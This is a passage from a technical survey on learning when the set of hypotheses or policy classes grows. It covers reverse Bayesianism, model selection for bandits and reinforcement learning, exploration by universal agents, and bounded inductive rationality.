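The repair gives up evidence that the food inspector already has. Suppose she gives contaminated strips a prior of one third, the same as each of the other two hypotheses. Under the forward-looking rule, the five positive tests do not count in favour of contamination, so its posterior is also one third, and an unclean kitchen remains twice as probable. Each further positive test multiplies the odds in favour of contamination by five. She would need six more to reach the odds of 3,125 to 1 that the hybrid rule gives her immediately.

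This loss matters in science, where theories often gain support from facts that were already known. A forward-looking learner would give general relativity no credit for explaining an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had puzzled over for decades.

One argument for the rule is that counting the old data can count them twice if they prompted someone to propose the hypothesis and influenced its prior. This is a good objection to counting them for the colleague's coin hypotheses, which simply copy the record. It is much weaker for the hypothesis of contaminated strips, a simple idea that the inspector could have had before ordering anything.

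Priors based on description length, like the SRM weights, are one way to distinguish the two cases. Reproducing t arbitrary tosses takes about t bits, so a hypothesis that copies the record would get a prior of about 2^(−t), which cancels its advantage in likelihood. The hypothesis that the strips were contaminated has a short description, so it would keep most of the advantage it gained from the five tests. But the description language would have to express any hypothesis that someone later proposes.

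Sterkenburg and de Heide also assume that the learner must accept every hypothesis it receives. In practice, people usually look for new hypotheses when the current ones fit badly, but deciding to open a richer class raises its own problems.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists have studied the same kind of change under the name "growing awareness". Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, consider a decision maker who may discover a new action, a new consequence, or a new link between the two. French doctors in Panama, for example, missed such a link when they stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They didn't know that the mosquitoes breeding in the water spread yellow fever.

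From axioms about choice, Karni and Vierø derive the rule that a discovery should not change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. If p is the old probability and q the new one, then for any two old states s and t to which the decision maker gave positive probability,

p(s)/p(t) = q(s)/q(t).

A new action divides each old state into several, and the rule then applies to their total probability. The name comes from running Bayes's rule backwards, since conditioning the new beliefs on the old set of possibilities would give the old beliefs.

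Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability the new possibilities get. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) illustrates what else is needed with a regulator who believes that fracking never causes an accident and that importing liquefied gas causes one with probability 0.1. The regulator then learns that fracking causes an accident with probability 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism reduces the probabilities of the two old states, with and without a gas accident, from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.08 and 0.72. If the two kinds of accident are independent, the corresponding new states with a fracking accident get 0.02 and 0.18. Without independence, the regulator would also have to know how the two kinds of accident are correlated.

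Preserving the probability ratios among old hypotheses does not guarantee convergence. The silent and hybrid rules both preserve these ratios, and both fail in the coin examples. Convergence depends on how much probability new hypotheses receive, which reverse Bayesianism does not specify.

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules that do set a probability for novelty, for the simpler case of sampling objects of unknown kinds. The oldest rule, due to Augustus De Morgan, assigns probability 1/(T + 1) to the next object being of a new kind after T draws. This rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, but its novelty probabilities sum to infinity. If new hypotheses received posteriors on this scale, they would eventually use up any finite reserve.

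Preserving ratios can also be wrong when a discovery brings information, which the model in *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) allows for. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A doctor tells him that C has two variants and that his tests rule one out. If he considers the variants equally likely, his probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as probable as B, but it is now four times as probable as C instead of twice. Piermont's rule extends the old beliefs to the finer possibilities and then conditions on the evidence.

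The food inspector's case shows why it matters how we describe the possibilities. The probability ratio of "clean kitchen, working strips" to "unclean kitchen, working strips" stays at one to over three million. But if the strips are probably contaminated, the tests provide almost no evidence about the kitchen, and the probability that it is clean returns to nearly one half.

### Can the catch-all have a probability?

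The forward-looking rule needs a number for the catch-all, which Shimony and many later writers thought nobody could sensibly provide. Some philosophers therefore reject orthodox Bayesianism, the view that a rational agent has probabilities over a fixed space of all possibilities and changes them only by conditioning on evidence. They argue that orthodoxy can represent the discovery of a new possibility only by using a catch-all, and that nobody can tell how well the evidence supports a catch-all because nobody knows what it contains.

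De Canson says in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that this argument fails because one can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to spell out its content. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it could be only a novel, poems, or "something else". If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, "something else" may well be the most probable answer. Or the recipient may know exactly what novels and poems are and still have no idea which is more likely. The catch-all is therefore not the only hypothesis that can be hard to assign a probability to.

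De Canson adds that orthodox Bayesianism requires a catch-all even if the agent never discovers anything new, because an agent with a probability for "a novel or poems" must also have one for its negation, "something else". Learning about short stories then splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still", just as learning about prose poems splits "poems" into prose and verse. On this view, new hypotheses need no special rule.

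This is a convincing defence of giving the catch-all a prior, but in the coin example the catch-all also needs a likelihood. In the vocal version, the old catch-all's prior times its likelihood must equal the sum of the same products for the new hypothesis and the remaining catch-all. If the catch-all had a likelihood of 2^(−t), like the fair coin, a hypothesis that fits ten tosses perfectly could have a prior of at most 1/2,048. The hybrid learner gave it a prior of 1/220, which was possible only because the catch-all had no specified likelihood.

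## Learning by acting: nested policy classes in bandits and reinforcement learning

A Bayesian learner can score every hypothesis on every outcome, even hypotheses it considers unlikely, but an agent usually can't do the same for its policies because it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If every lending rule in the bank's policy class refuses young applicants, its records contain no evidence on whether a larger class that accepts some of them would do better. The class in use therefore affects the data available for judging a larger one.

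### Growth is cheap when every outcome is visible

In prediction with expert advice, a learner combines the forecasts of several experts, then learns from the outcome how well each did. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) allows new experts to arrive at any time. Its GrowingHedge algorithm predicts with a weighted average of the forecasts, in which an expert's weight falls exponentially with its past loss. A new expert has no past loss, so the algorithm assigns it the learner's own past loss, as the forward-looking rule does for new Bayesian hypotheses.

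For every expert, the learner's regret since that expert arrived is at most

(1/η) · ln(sum of all initial weights / that expert's initial weight).

The constant η depends on the loss and is 1 for log loss. With equal initial weights, the bound is ln(M)/η, where M is the number of experts so far. If one expert arrives every round for a million rounds, the total regret in log loss against any of them is at most 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits. The initial weights need not sum to 1, so the learner can keep giving each new expert the same initial weight.

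With M experts and T rounds, the regret per round vanishes if ln(M)/T → 0, so M can grow at any rate slower than exponential in T. There are 2^k cell rules, so for them this is the familiar condition k/n → 0. But the theorem requires a loss with suitable curvature, such as log loss or squared loss on a bounded interval, and the computation in each round is proportional to M.

### What the agent is trying to achieve

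In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees some information (the context) each round, chooses one of K actions and observes only that action's loss. For a single finite policy class Π, a standard algorithm, Exp4, has regret of order √(K·T·ln|Π|) over T rounds. Reinforcement learning adds states that depend on earlier actions. Most results below assume that the state resets after each episode, so no mistake is permanent.

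In the cell example, each bet revealed the label whether the agent won or lost, so the agent could work out what every other rule would have won. It was therefore not really a bandit learner. Suppose the agent can also decline to bet and receive a fixed payment, but then never sees the label. If it always declines, it learns nothing about any betting rule.

With nested policy classes, the agent's regret should scale with the smallest adequate class, even though the agent doesn't know which class that is. *Online Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Lee, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) states this goal for L learning algorithms, each with its own class. Algorithm i has a known regret bound R_i·√T, which holds if its class can represent the environment. If i* is the first algorithm whose class can do so, the combined agent should have regret of order R_(i*)·L^α·T^β,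 with β as close to 1/2 as possible.

SRM solves the corresponding problem in supervised learning. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that similar results exist for online learning when all outcomes are visible, but work on bandit feedback began only recently. The difficulty is that the learner must identify the right class "while making irrevocable decisions and incurring regret" (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, *Model selection for contextual bandits*, 2019).

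### Running learners side by side

One approach keeps a base learner for each class and chooses one to act each round. Suppose learner i has a regret bound of d_i·√n after n turns. Regret balancing gives the next turn to the learner with the lowest current bound, which keeps the bounds roughly equal.

It also checks each learner's rewards against its bound. If the bound is correct, the learner's average reward plus d_i/√n, plus a margin for noise, is at least the best achievable average. Suppose learner A has d = 2 and has averaged 0.60 over 10,000 turns, while learner B has d = 4 and has averaged 0.70 over 2,500 turns. Both bounds equal 200. With noise margins of 0.02 for A and 0.04 for B, A's bound implies that no policy averages more than 0.60 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.64, but B's rewards show that at least 0.70 - 0.04 = 0.66 is possible. A's bound must be false, probably because its class is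 too small, so the algorithm drops A. Because the check relies on comparing learners, it drops none of them if they all perform equally badly.

The original version, which Aldo Pacchiano and others proposed in 2020, needs the values d_i in advance. A 2024 algorithm by Christoph Dann and others, D³RB, starts with a low guess for each learner and doubles it whenever the learner fails the check. With M learners, of which the best has coefficient d*, its regret is of order

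d*·M·√T + d*²·√(M·T).

Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, show that a learner's share of the turns is proportional to 1/d_i², so A would get 80% and B 20%. They tested D³RB on four Atari games with three neural network architectures as base learners. In every game, the architecture that did best on its own got the most turns, from 41% in Ms. Pac-Man to 58% in Pong, and D³RB performed about as well as that architecture alone. The experiments were small, with three random seeds each.

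An ordinary bandit algorithm that treats each base learner as an action does worse. In simulated robot control with five step sizes, Afshar and Pacchiano found that one such algorithm, UCB, settled on the step size that was best early in training, and its performance then levelled off. UCB relies on each action's average reward staying fixed, but a learner's reward changes as it learns. This matters for nested classes because the richer class often performs worse at first, as the richer model did on *Dorian Gray*.

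*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) gives a version for agents with a prior over environments. Each round, the agent draws an environment from its posterior, calculates the regret each learner would have had there, and runs the learner with the least. The bound, d*·M·√T + √(M·T), no longer contains d*². For d* = 10, four learners and a million rounds, the bound falls from about 240,000 to 42,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But it holds only on average over the prior, which has to be correct. Also, d* is now the best learner's coefficient in the hardest environment the prior allows, so the theorem does not guarantee lower regret when the environment turns out to be simple.

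### Starting with the smallest class

Lee and colleagues' algorithm, Explore-Commit-Eliminate, starts with the simplest learner as its candidate. In episode t, it runs a randomly chosen richer learner with probability 1/t^κ, and otherwise runs the candidate. If a richer learner's average reward exceeds the candidate's by more than the candidate's regret bound and noise can explain, the algorithm permanently rejects the candidate and replaces it with the next richer learner.

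The occasional trials are necessary because a class that is too small can make its own policy look good. For example, if the class treats two different states as the same, the learner may never discover that one of them offers a better option.

The choice of κ balances two costs. Exploration takes about T^(1−κ) episodes. The richer learner also has only about t^(1−κ) episodes of experience, so its own average regret is still of order R/t^((1−κ)/2), and the candidate can fall short by that much without failing the test. Over T episodes, this undetected loss adds up to order R·T^((1+κ)/2). The exponents are equal at κ = 1/3, which gives total regret of order

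H·L·T^(2/3) + R_(i*)·(i*)^(1/3)·L^(1/2)·T^(2/3),

where H is the number of steps in an episode. With κ = 1/3, the algorithm spends about 15,000 of the first million episodes exploring.

A learner that knew the right class would have regret of order √T. At a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. √T/T falls to 0.001 after a million episodes, but T^(2/3)/T takes a billion. However, the T^(2/3) bound is linear in R, while D³RB's bound contains the square of the corresponding coefficient. If we ignore the number of learners, D³RB has the better bound at a million episodes only when the coefficient is below 10.

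Lee and colleagues recover the √T rate when the best policy in every smaller class is worse than the best in class i* by a fixed gap Δ. With κ = 1/2, the regret is then of order H·L·√T + R·√T, plus a term that does not grow with T but contains L²·R⁴/Δ³ for each smaller class. For R = 10 and Δ = 0.1, R⁴/Δ³ alone is ten million, which exceeds R·√T until T reaches about a trillion episodes.

### Testing whether a class fits

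Ghosh and Chowdhury (2022), in *Model Selection in Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximations*, check whether a class is too small by testing how well it predicts what the agent has observed, which is more direct than judging it by rewards. Their algorithm works in stages, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of a stage, it fits every class to all the data so far by least squares, then uses the smallest class whose error is close to that of the largest. Each observation helps to test all the classes, so the agent doesn't need to try them in turn.

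The regret is the √T regret of a learner that knows the right class, plus a selection cost of order

ln T · max{ln(1/δ)/(Δ²/2 − 4η)², ln(N/δ)},

where δ is the failure probability and N measures the size of the largest class. This is the closest result here to SRM, because the cost of not knowing the class is an added term that becomes negligible. But SRM's extra cost depends on the position of the right class, whereas this one depends on the largest class, so the method cannot handle an endless list.

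The numbers Δ and η come from a strong assumption called separability. If two actions have true expected rewards within η of each other, then every function in the classes that are too small must give the first action a value at least Δ away from the second's true reward. A class that is too small must therefore be noticeably wrong about every action the agent tries. The cell classes fail this kind of condition because the best four-cell rule is exactly right except in the cell that contains 1/3. Ghosh and Chowdhury leave removing the assumption to later work.

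Informative data can also keep the regret from model selection low in other settings. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an agent that chooses among candidate models of a system it controls. If the system's behaviour stays varied enough to distinguish the models, regret grows only logarithmically with both the time horizon and the number of candidates.

### The Pareto frontier

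Foster and others asked in 2020 whether an agent could always adapt to the right policy class with only a modest increase in regret. Marinov and Zimmert proved in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (2021) that it cannot. Their counterexample resembles the betting problem with an option to decline.

The small class contains one policy, which always declines to bet and receives 1/2 + Δ/4 per round. The larger class adds k betting rules whose bets are independent. Either all k rules win half the time, or one unknown rule wins with probability 1/2 + Δ/2. Any bet reveals the label, which tests all k rules at once, but declining reveals nothing useful.

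Suppose we want regret of at most C·√T against always declining. If no rule is good, each bet adds Δ/4 to the regret on average, so the agent can make only about 4C·√T/Δ bets. Marinov and Zimmert prove that the agent needs on the order of ln(k)/Δ² bets to detect that a good rule exists. If Δ is a little below ln(k)/(4C·√T), an agent that keeps to this limit will stop betting before it can detect a good rule. It will then lose Δ/4 per round by declining, for a total of order (ln(k)/C)·√T. Lowering C to limit the regret from unnecessary bets therefore increases the loss when a good rule exists.

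Marinov and Zimmert also give an algorithm that achieves this trade-off, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the numbers of classes and actions. For any chosen C, its regret against each class Π_m is of order max{C, ln|Π_m|/C}·√T. The table omits the other factors and shows the regret over a million rounds for a very small class and for a class of 2^64 policies, the number of 64-cell rules.

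| C | Regret against the small class | Regret against the large class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 6.7 | 6,700 | 6,700 |

Exp4 would have regret of about 6,700 if it used the large class from the start. An agent with C = 1 needs about 44 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. SRM needed about 9% more samples when the right number of cells, 64, was not known in advance.

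The frontier also limits how fast a policy class can grow. With C fixed, average regret against the largest class vanishes only if ln|Π| grows more slowly than √T. When all outcomes are visible, ln|Π| only has to grow more slowly than T. An agent can allow this faster growth by raising C along with the class, but it then loses its advantage when a small class would have been enough.

The exact trade-off for independent, identically distributed rounds applies to agents that choose a policy before seeing the context. A separate theorem covers all agents and still rules out the guarantee that Foster and others asked about.

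The negative result depends on how hard it is to detect that a better policy exists. In Marinov and Zimmert's problem, detecting a good policy takes about as many observations as finding it. Detection can be easier in linear problems. With d features and n observations, the error in estimating the best achievable reward is of order √d/n, compared with d/n for estimating the best policy. Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo use this difference to get regret of order d^(1/3)·T^(2/3) over T rounds for the smallest adequate d, if the features vary enough. Lee and colleagues knew of no comparable method for reinforcement learning.

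### A lock with 2^H combinations

In reinforcement learning, even a short episode can allow a huge number of action sequences. For example, an agent might face a lock with H switches. In each episode it sets the switches up or down one at a time, and it learns whether it gets a reward only after setting the last one. There are 2^H possible sequences, more than a billion for H = 30.

*Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses a problem of this form with two nested classes. In the small class, all sequences have the same chance of reward, while in the large class the chance can differ between sequences. If the small class is right, every sequence gives a reward with probability 1/2 and there is nothing to learn. Otherwise, one sequence gives a reward with probability 1/2 + 2ε. Telling these cases apart takes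 on the order of 2^H/ε² episodes. With H = 30 switches, a million episodes could try fewer than 0.1% of the sequences.

If the small class is right, an algorithm that adapts to the right class should stop after a number of episodes polynomial in H. But it cannot determine by then whether a better sequence exists, so it would also stop too early when the large class is right. Modi and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with a sample size polynomial in H and the size of the smallest adequate class. Lee and colleagues' regret bound doesn't contradict this, because their agent never has to declare that it has finished. Their bound for the large class is also uninformative until the number of episodes is exponential in H.

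The difficulty disappears if the agent knows the best achievable reward, because it can then try classes of increasing size and stop when its measured reward is close enough to that value. Modi and colleagues show that this method increases the sample size needed for the right class by only logarithmic factors. Finding the one good sequence still takes exponentially many episodes, but an agent can stop at once if it knows that the best possible reward is 1/2.

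Without nesting, even very simple classes can be hard to choose among. Modi and colleagues give each of the 2^H sequences its own class, which puts that sequence in one group and all the others in a second. If only one sequence gives a reward, the agent has to try almost all of them, so the amount of data it needs is proportional to the number of classes. With SRM, that amount would grow with the logarithm of the number of classes.

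### Choosing a class from a fixed record

An agent that cannot experiment has to choose its class from past data. *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for contextual bandits with linear classes. For a single class, regret depends on approximation error, statistical complexity and coverage, meaning how well the data represent the actions a good policy would take. Supervised learning involves only the first two, which SRM can balance.

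Suppose a hospital's records contain 10,000 patients who received treatment A, half of whom recovered, and four who received treatment B. In a small class, B's recovery rate is fixed at 1.2 times A's, which makes it 60%. In a larger class, the two rates can differ freely. If the small class is right, someone who knew this would choose B. If B's true rate is 40%, someone who knew that the large class was needed would choose A, because four patients are too few to justify choosing B. In either case, a regret bound for the right class is about 0.01. But four patients are also too few to reliably distinguish 60% from 40%, so any selection method will choose the wrong treatment at least 35% of the time in one of the two cases, for an expected loss of about 0.035.

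More records of A reduce the 0.01 towards zero but leave the 0.035 unchanged, so the ratio between them has no upper limit. Lee and colleagues, who also use an unbalanced dataset and nested classes, prove a general result: for any factor and any selection method, there is a problem in which the method's expected regret is at least that many times the best single-class bound. An agent that could still experiment would give B to a few hundred more patients.

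Selection becomes possible again if one of the three sources of error can be ignored. If every class is correct, the agent can cautiously estimate each action's reward under each class and take the action with the highest estimate. If the recorded data cover all actions well enough, the agent can hold out part of them and choose the class that best predicts the held-out rewards. This adds an error of order m^(−1/4) for m held-out examples, which is larger than the usual m^(−1/2). For 10,000 examples, the two values are 0.1 and 0.01.

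## Agents that consider every computable hypothesis in turn

An agent that chooses among a few policy classes depends on its designer to include an adequate one. It can reduce this dependence by including in its hypothesis class every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are countably many programs, so the agent can number these environments, give each a positive prior probability and consider more of them over time. The theory of such agents also does not assume that the environment restarts after each episode, so the next observation can depend on the entire past, and a mistake can be permanent.

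### Thompson sampling in any computable environment

At each step, the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on its list, the gap between the best possible value and the value of its policy tends to zero. Both values are measured from the agent's current situation, so past losses do not count.

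In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) analyse an agent that draws one environment at random according to its posterior probabilities. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover nearly all the discounted weight of future rewards, then draws again. For example, if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the next 22 steps carry 90% of the weight. For any countable list that contains the true environment, the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value tends to zero, a property called asymptotic optimality in mean.

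To explain why this works, Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, divides the environments into three groups. Good environments have a best policy that also does well in the true environment. Others predict more reward than the true environment can deliver, and they lose probability when the agent acts on them and gets less. The rest predict too little reward. Acting on them may not reveal the error, but they lose probability when the agent draws a good environment and earns more than they predicted. The agent keeps drawing good environments because the posterior of the true one does not tend to zero. Every hypothesis has its prior from the start, so none can be added later and overfit past data, as happened with the hybrid Bayesian learner.

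Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to tend to zero with probability one, which Thompson sampling does not achieve. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one action always pays 1/2. The agent can also take a detour that pays nothing at first. In environment k, the detour leads to a better reward from time k onwards, but in the true environment it never does. A failed detour at time t rules out every k up to t but no later one. The agent therefore always has some chance of drawing a later k, and it repeats the detour infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning back halfway is worth 0.45 and continuing at most 0.405, so the gap returns to at least 0.045 each time. The expected gap still tends to zero because the detours become rarer.

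Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) found a randomized policy that is, provided the agent's planning horizon does not keep growing. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so its probability of exploring tends to zero. Inq also decides at each step whether to continue exploring, because committing to long periods of exploration would make its value repeatedly drop, as happens with Thompson sampling.

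### Environments that forgive mistakes

When an agent is judged from its present situation, the guarantee is easy to meet after a disaster. If every action from then on yields a reward of 0, every policy is optimal.

Regret does include the loss from the disaster, but no agent can keep regret low in every environment. Suppose that in one environment the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 0, and in another the doors are swapped. An agent that must choose a door at the first step will have regret proportional to the number of steps in at least one of these environments.

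Leike and colleagues therefore add an assumption called recoverability. It compares an agent that always follows the best policy with one that behaves as badly as possible until time t and then switches to the best policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values at time t tends to zero as t grows. Under this assumption and some conditions on the discounting, asymptotic optimality in mean implies that regret per step tends to zero.

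The recoverability assumption is strong because it restricts the discounting as well as the environment. Suppose a robot always needs ten steps to walk back from a wrong turn. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the next ten steps always carry 65% of the remaining discount weight, so the environment does not count as recoverable. The share carried by those steps has to shrink over time. If the reward at time t has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the share is about 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000.

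Conversely, low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. An agent that chooses a worthless option at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise earns the maximum of 1 per step, has a regret of 20 after a million steps, but its gap from the optimum at those steps never shrinks.

### Trying everything, including the traps

An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has to explore so much that it may do itself irreversible harm. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that for any event, including its own destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability one either cause the event or reach a point after which it has no recognizable opportunity to cause it.

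Their proof shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it keeps coming across a red button but stops pressing it after five presses. Some computable environment matches the true one except that a sixth press brings the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two, so an agent that is optimal in both must eventually press again. The same argument applies after any number of presses. If each press has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, it survives 1,000 presses with probability 37% and 10,000 with probability 0.005%.

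The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. A slightly weaker version covers agents whose gap tends to zero only on average over time.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before this became impossible. This half of the result is less convincing, since people might remove a button that would destroy the agent, and the agent would lose very little. The theorem also does not specify when the harm occurs, so it is as uninformative about finite times as the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. But it does show that asymptotic optimality is a poor design goal where traps exist, because an agent that avoids danger forever by refusing to explore is not asymptotically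 optimal.

A Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward may refuse in this way. In one of their examples, a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, but there is an even chance that it always gives 0. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent will get only half the available reward from then on.

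As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching. In the limit, its value is at least the mentor's and its probability of handing over control tends to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which a fifth of the cells, on average, contained traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed Inq, Thompson sampling, a third exploring agent and its own mentor, and it let the mentor act on about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, because it can still enter a trap when it overestimates an action's value. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, who may be far from optimal.

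### More traders every day

The guarantees above do not account for how much computation an agent needs. An agent with limited computing power can still work through an infinite list of hypotheses if it considers finitely many at a time and limits the influence of each.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount.

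There are infinitely many such strategies, so the algorithm combines them into a single trading firm that takes in more of them each day. Each strategy has a budget. If a strategy has $3 left and its next trade could lose $5, the algorithm shrinks the trade to three fifths of its size. The algorithm then sets the day's prices so that the firm can gain at most $2^(−n) on day n, or less than $1 over all days. If any strategy could exploit these prices, the firm could too, so no strategy can exploit them.

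The resulting probabilities are consistent in the limit, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds on convergence are poor and that their algorithm does not make decisions.

### Promises and estimates

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related theory for agents that do make decisions. In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. One option might pay the 10^100th binary digit of π, while another pays 0.6. An agent with unlimited computing power would work out the digit, but one that cannot predict it should treat it as a coin flip and take the 0.6.

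The theory also has to handle options whose payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose option A pays 1/2, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. Whichever option a deterministic agent chooses, the other pays more, so an agent that knew its choice would prefer the other option. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define rationality without using the rewards of options the agent did not take.

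In their theory, the agent chooses an option in each round and estimates the reward it will receive. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the promise exceeds the agent's estimate, and it can test a hypothesis only by choosing the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised.

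A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions. The first is no overestimation. With estimates e_t and rewards r_t, the average

(1/T) · Σ (e_t − r_t), summed over the first T rounds,

must be at most zero in the limit. The second condition, coverage, applies to each hypothesis. Either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or its record tends to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

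Coverage prevents an agent from avoiding overestimation by always estimating 0. If a hypothesis promises a reward of 0.6 and that promise always holds, its record never falls, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.6, and the first condition then requires an average reward of at least 0.6.

The agent judges a hypothesis by comparing each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that round, which corrects for differences in the available options. Average reward alone can rank hypotheses wrongly. Suppose the options are numbers, the reward is the number chosen, and one hypothesis always recommends the largest. If the agent happens to test it only when every number is below 1/2, that hypothesis will have a lower average reward than an inferior one tested on better sets of options.

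### An auction among hypotheses

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth, initially zero, and bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A round with three hypotheses might look like this:

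| Hypothesis | Promise | Wealth | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

B wins. A promises the most, but it has too little wealth to bid that much. If the reward is only 0.4, B's wealth falls to 0.5, which limits its next bid.

A hypothesis with no wealth would never get a test, so every hypothesis also receives an allowance in each round. The total allowance for each hypothesis must grow without limit, while the average amount paid out per round must tend to zero. One suitable allowance for hypothesis i in round n is

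A(n, i) = 1/(n·i²).

The no-overestimation property follows from adding up the hypotheses' wealth. The total equals the allowances plus the rewards minus the winning bids, and it cannot be negative because no hypothesis's wealth can be. Total overestimation, meaning winning bids minus rewards, can therefore never exceed the total allowance, which with this formula is only about 24 after a million rounds.

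Coverage holds because allowances never run out. If the agent stopped testing a hypothesis, the hypothesis's wealth would eventually exceed 1 and no longer limit its bids, so it would win whenever its promise was highest. If the agent still rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's wealth must be below its promise each time, so it must have lost nearly all of an unlimited allowance by failing to keep its promises.

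The auction as described has infinitely many bidders. To make it computable, Oesterheld and colleagues pay hypothesis i nothing until after round i, so only finitely many hypotheses are active in any round. If a program can list the hypotheses and each runs within some time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than they do, by a factor that must grow without bound but can grow arbitrarily slowly.

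The agent needs this extra time. If it ran within the same limit as its hypotheses, one of them could simulate it, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never choose what this hypothesis recommends, so it could never test the hypothesis and would keep rejecting it without evidence. This argument requires the agent to have at least two options and an estimate below 1 infinitely often. Similarly, no computable agent can cover every computable hypothesis, only those within some limit on running time.

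### What the agent earns

The main theorem about rewards generalizes the example of the hypothesis that always delivers 0.6. Suppose that in every round t, some option guarantees a reward of at least L_t, and an efficient program can identify that option and calculate L_t. Then in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L_t. When an option's payoff depends on the agent's choice, as in the example with options A and B, the theorem guarantees an average of 1/2, so the agent must choose A in nearly every round.

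A similar theorem covers payoffs that are determined but unpredictable. If no method within the agent's computing power can predict certain binary digits of π better than guessing, the agent learns to value a bet on them at 1/2. It takes the bet when the alternative pays less than 1/2 and declines when it pays more.

These theorems do not bound regret, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that minimizing regret can be a mistake. In one of their examples, the environment predicts the probability p that the agent will choose option A. A pays 1/4 + p/2, and B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always chooses A earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B has no regret but earns only 1/4.

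When two such agents play a game against each other, each earns at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice. Beyond that, the criterion allows many outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Some agents that satisfy the criterion come arbitrarily close to always cooperating, while others mostly defect.

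The theory is also limited to the reward in the current round. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 now but leaves only options that give 0 in all later rounds. An agent that takes it can still satisfy the criterion, because the best guaranteed reward from then on is 0. The theory therefore offers no more protection against traps than asymptotic optimality does.

### Waiting for hypothesis 10

The allowance formula makes it possible to calculate how long a good hypothesis may have to wait. By round N, hypothesis i has received

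(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/i², or about ln(N)/i².

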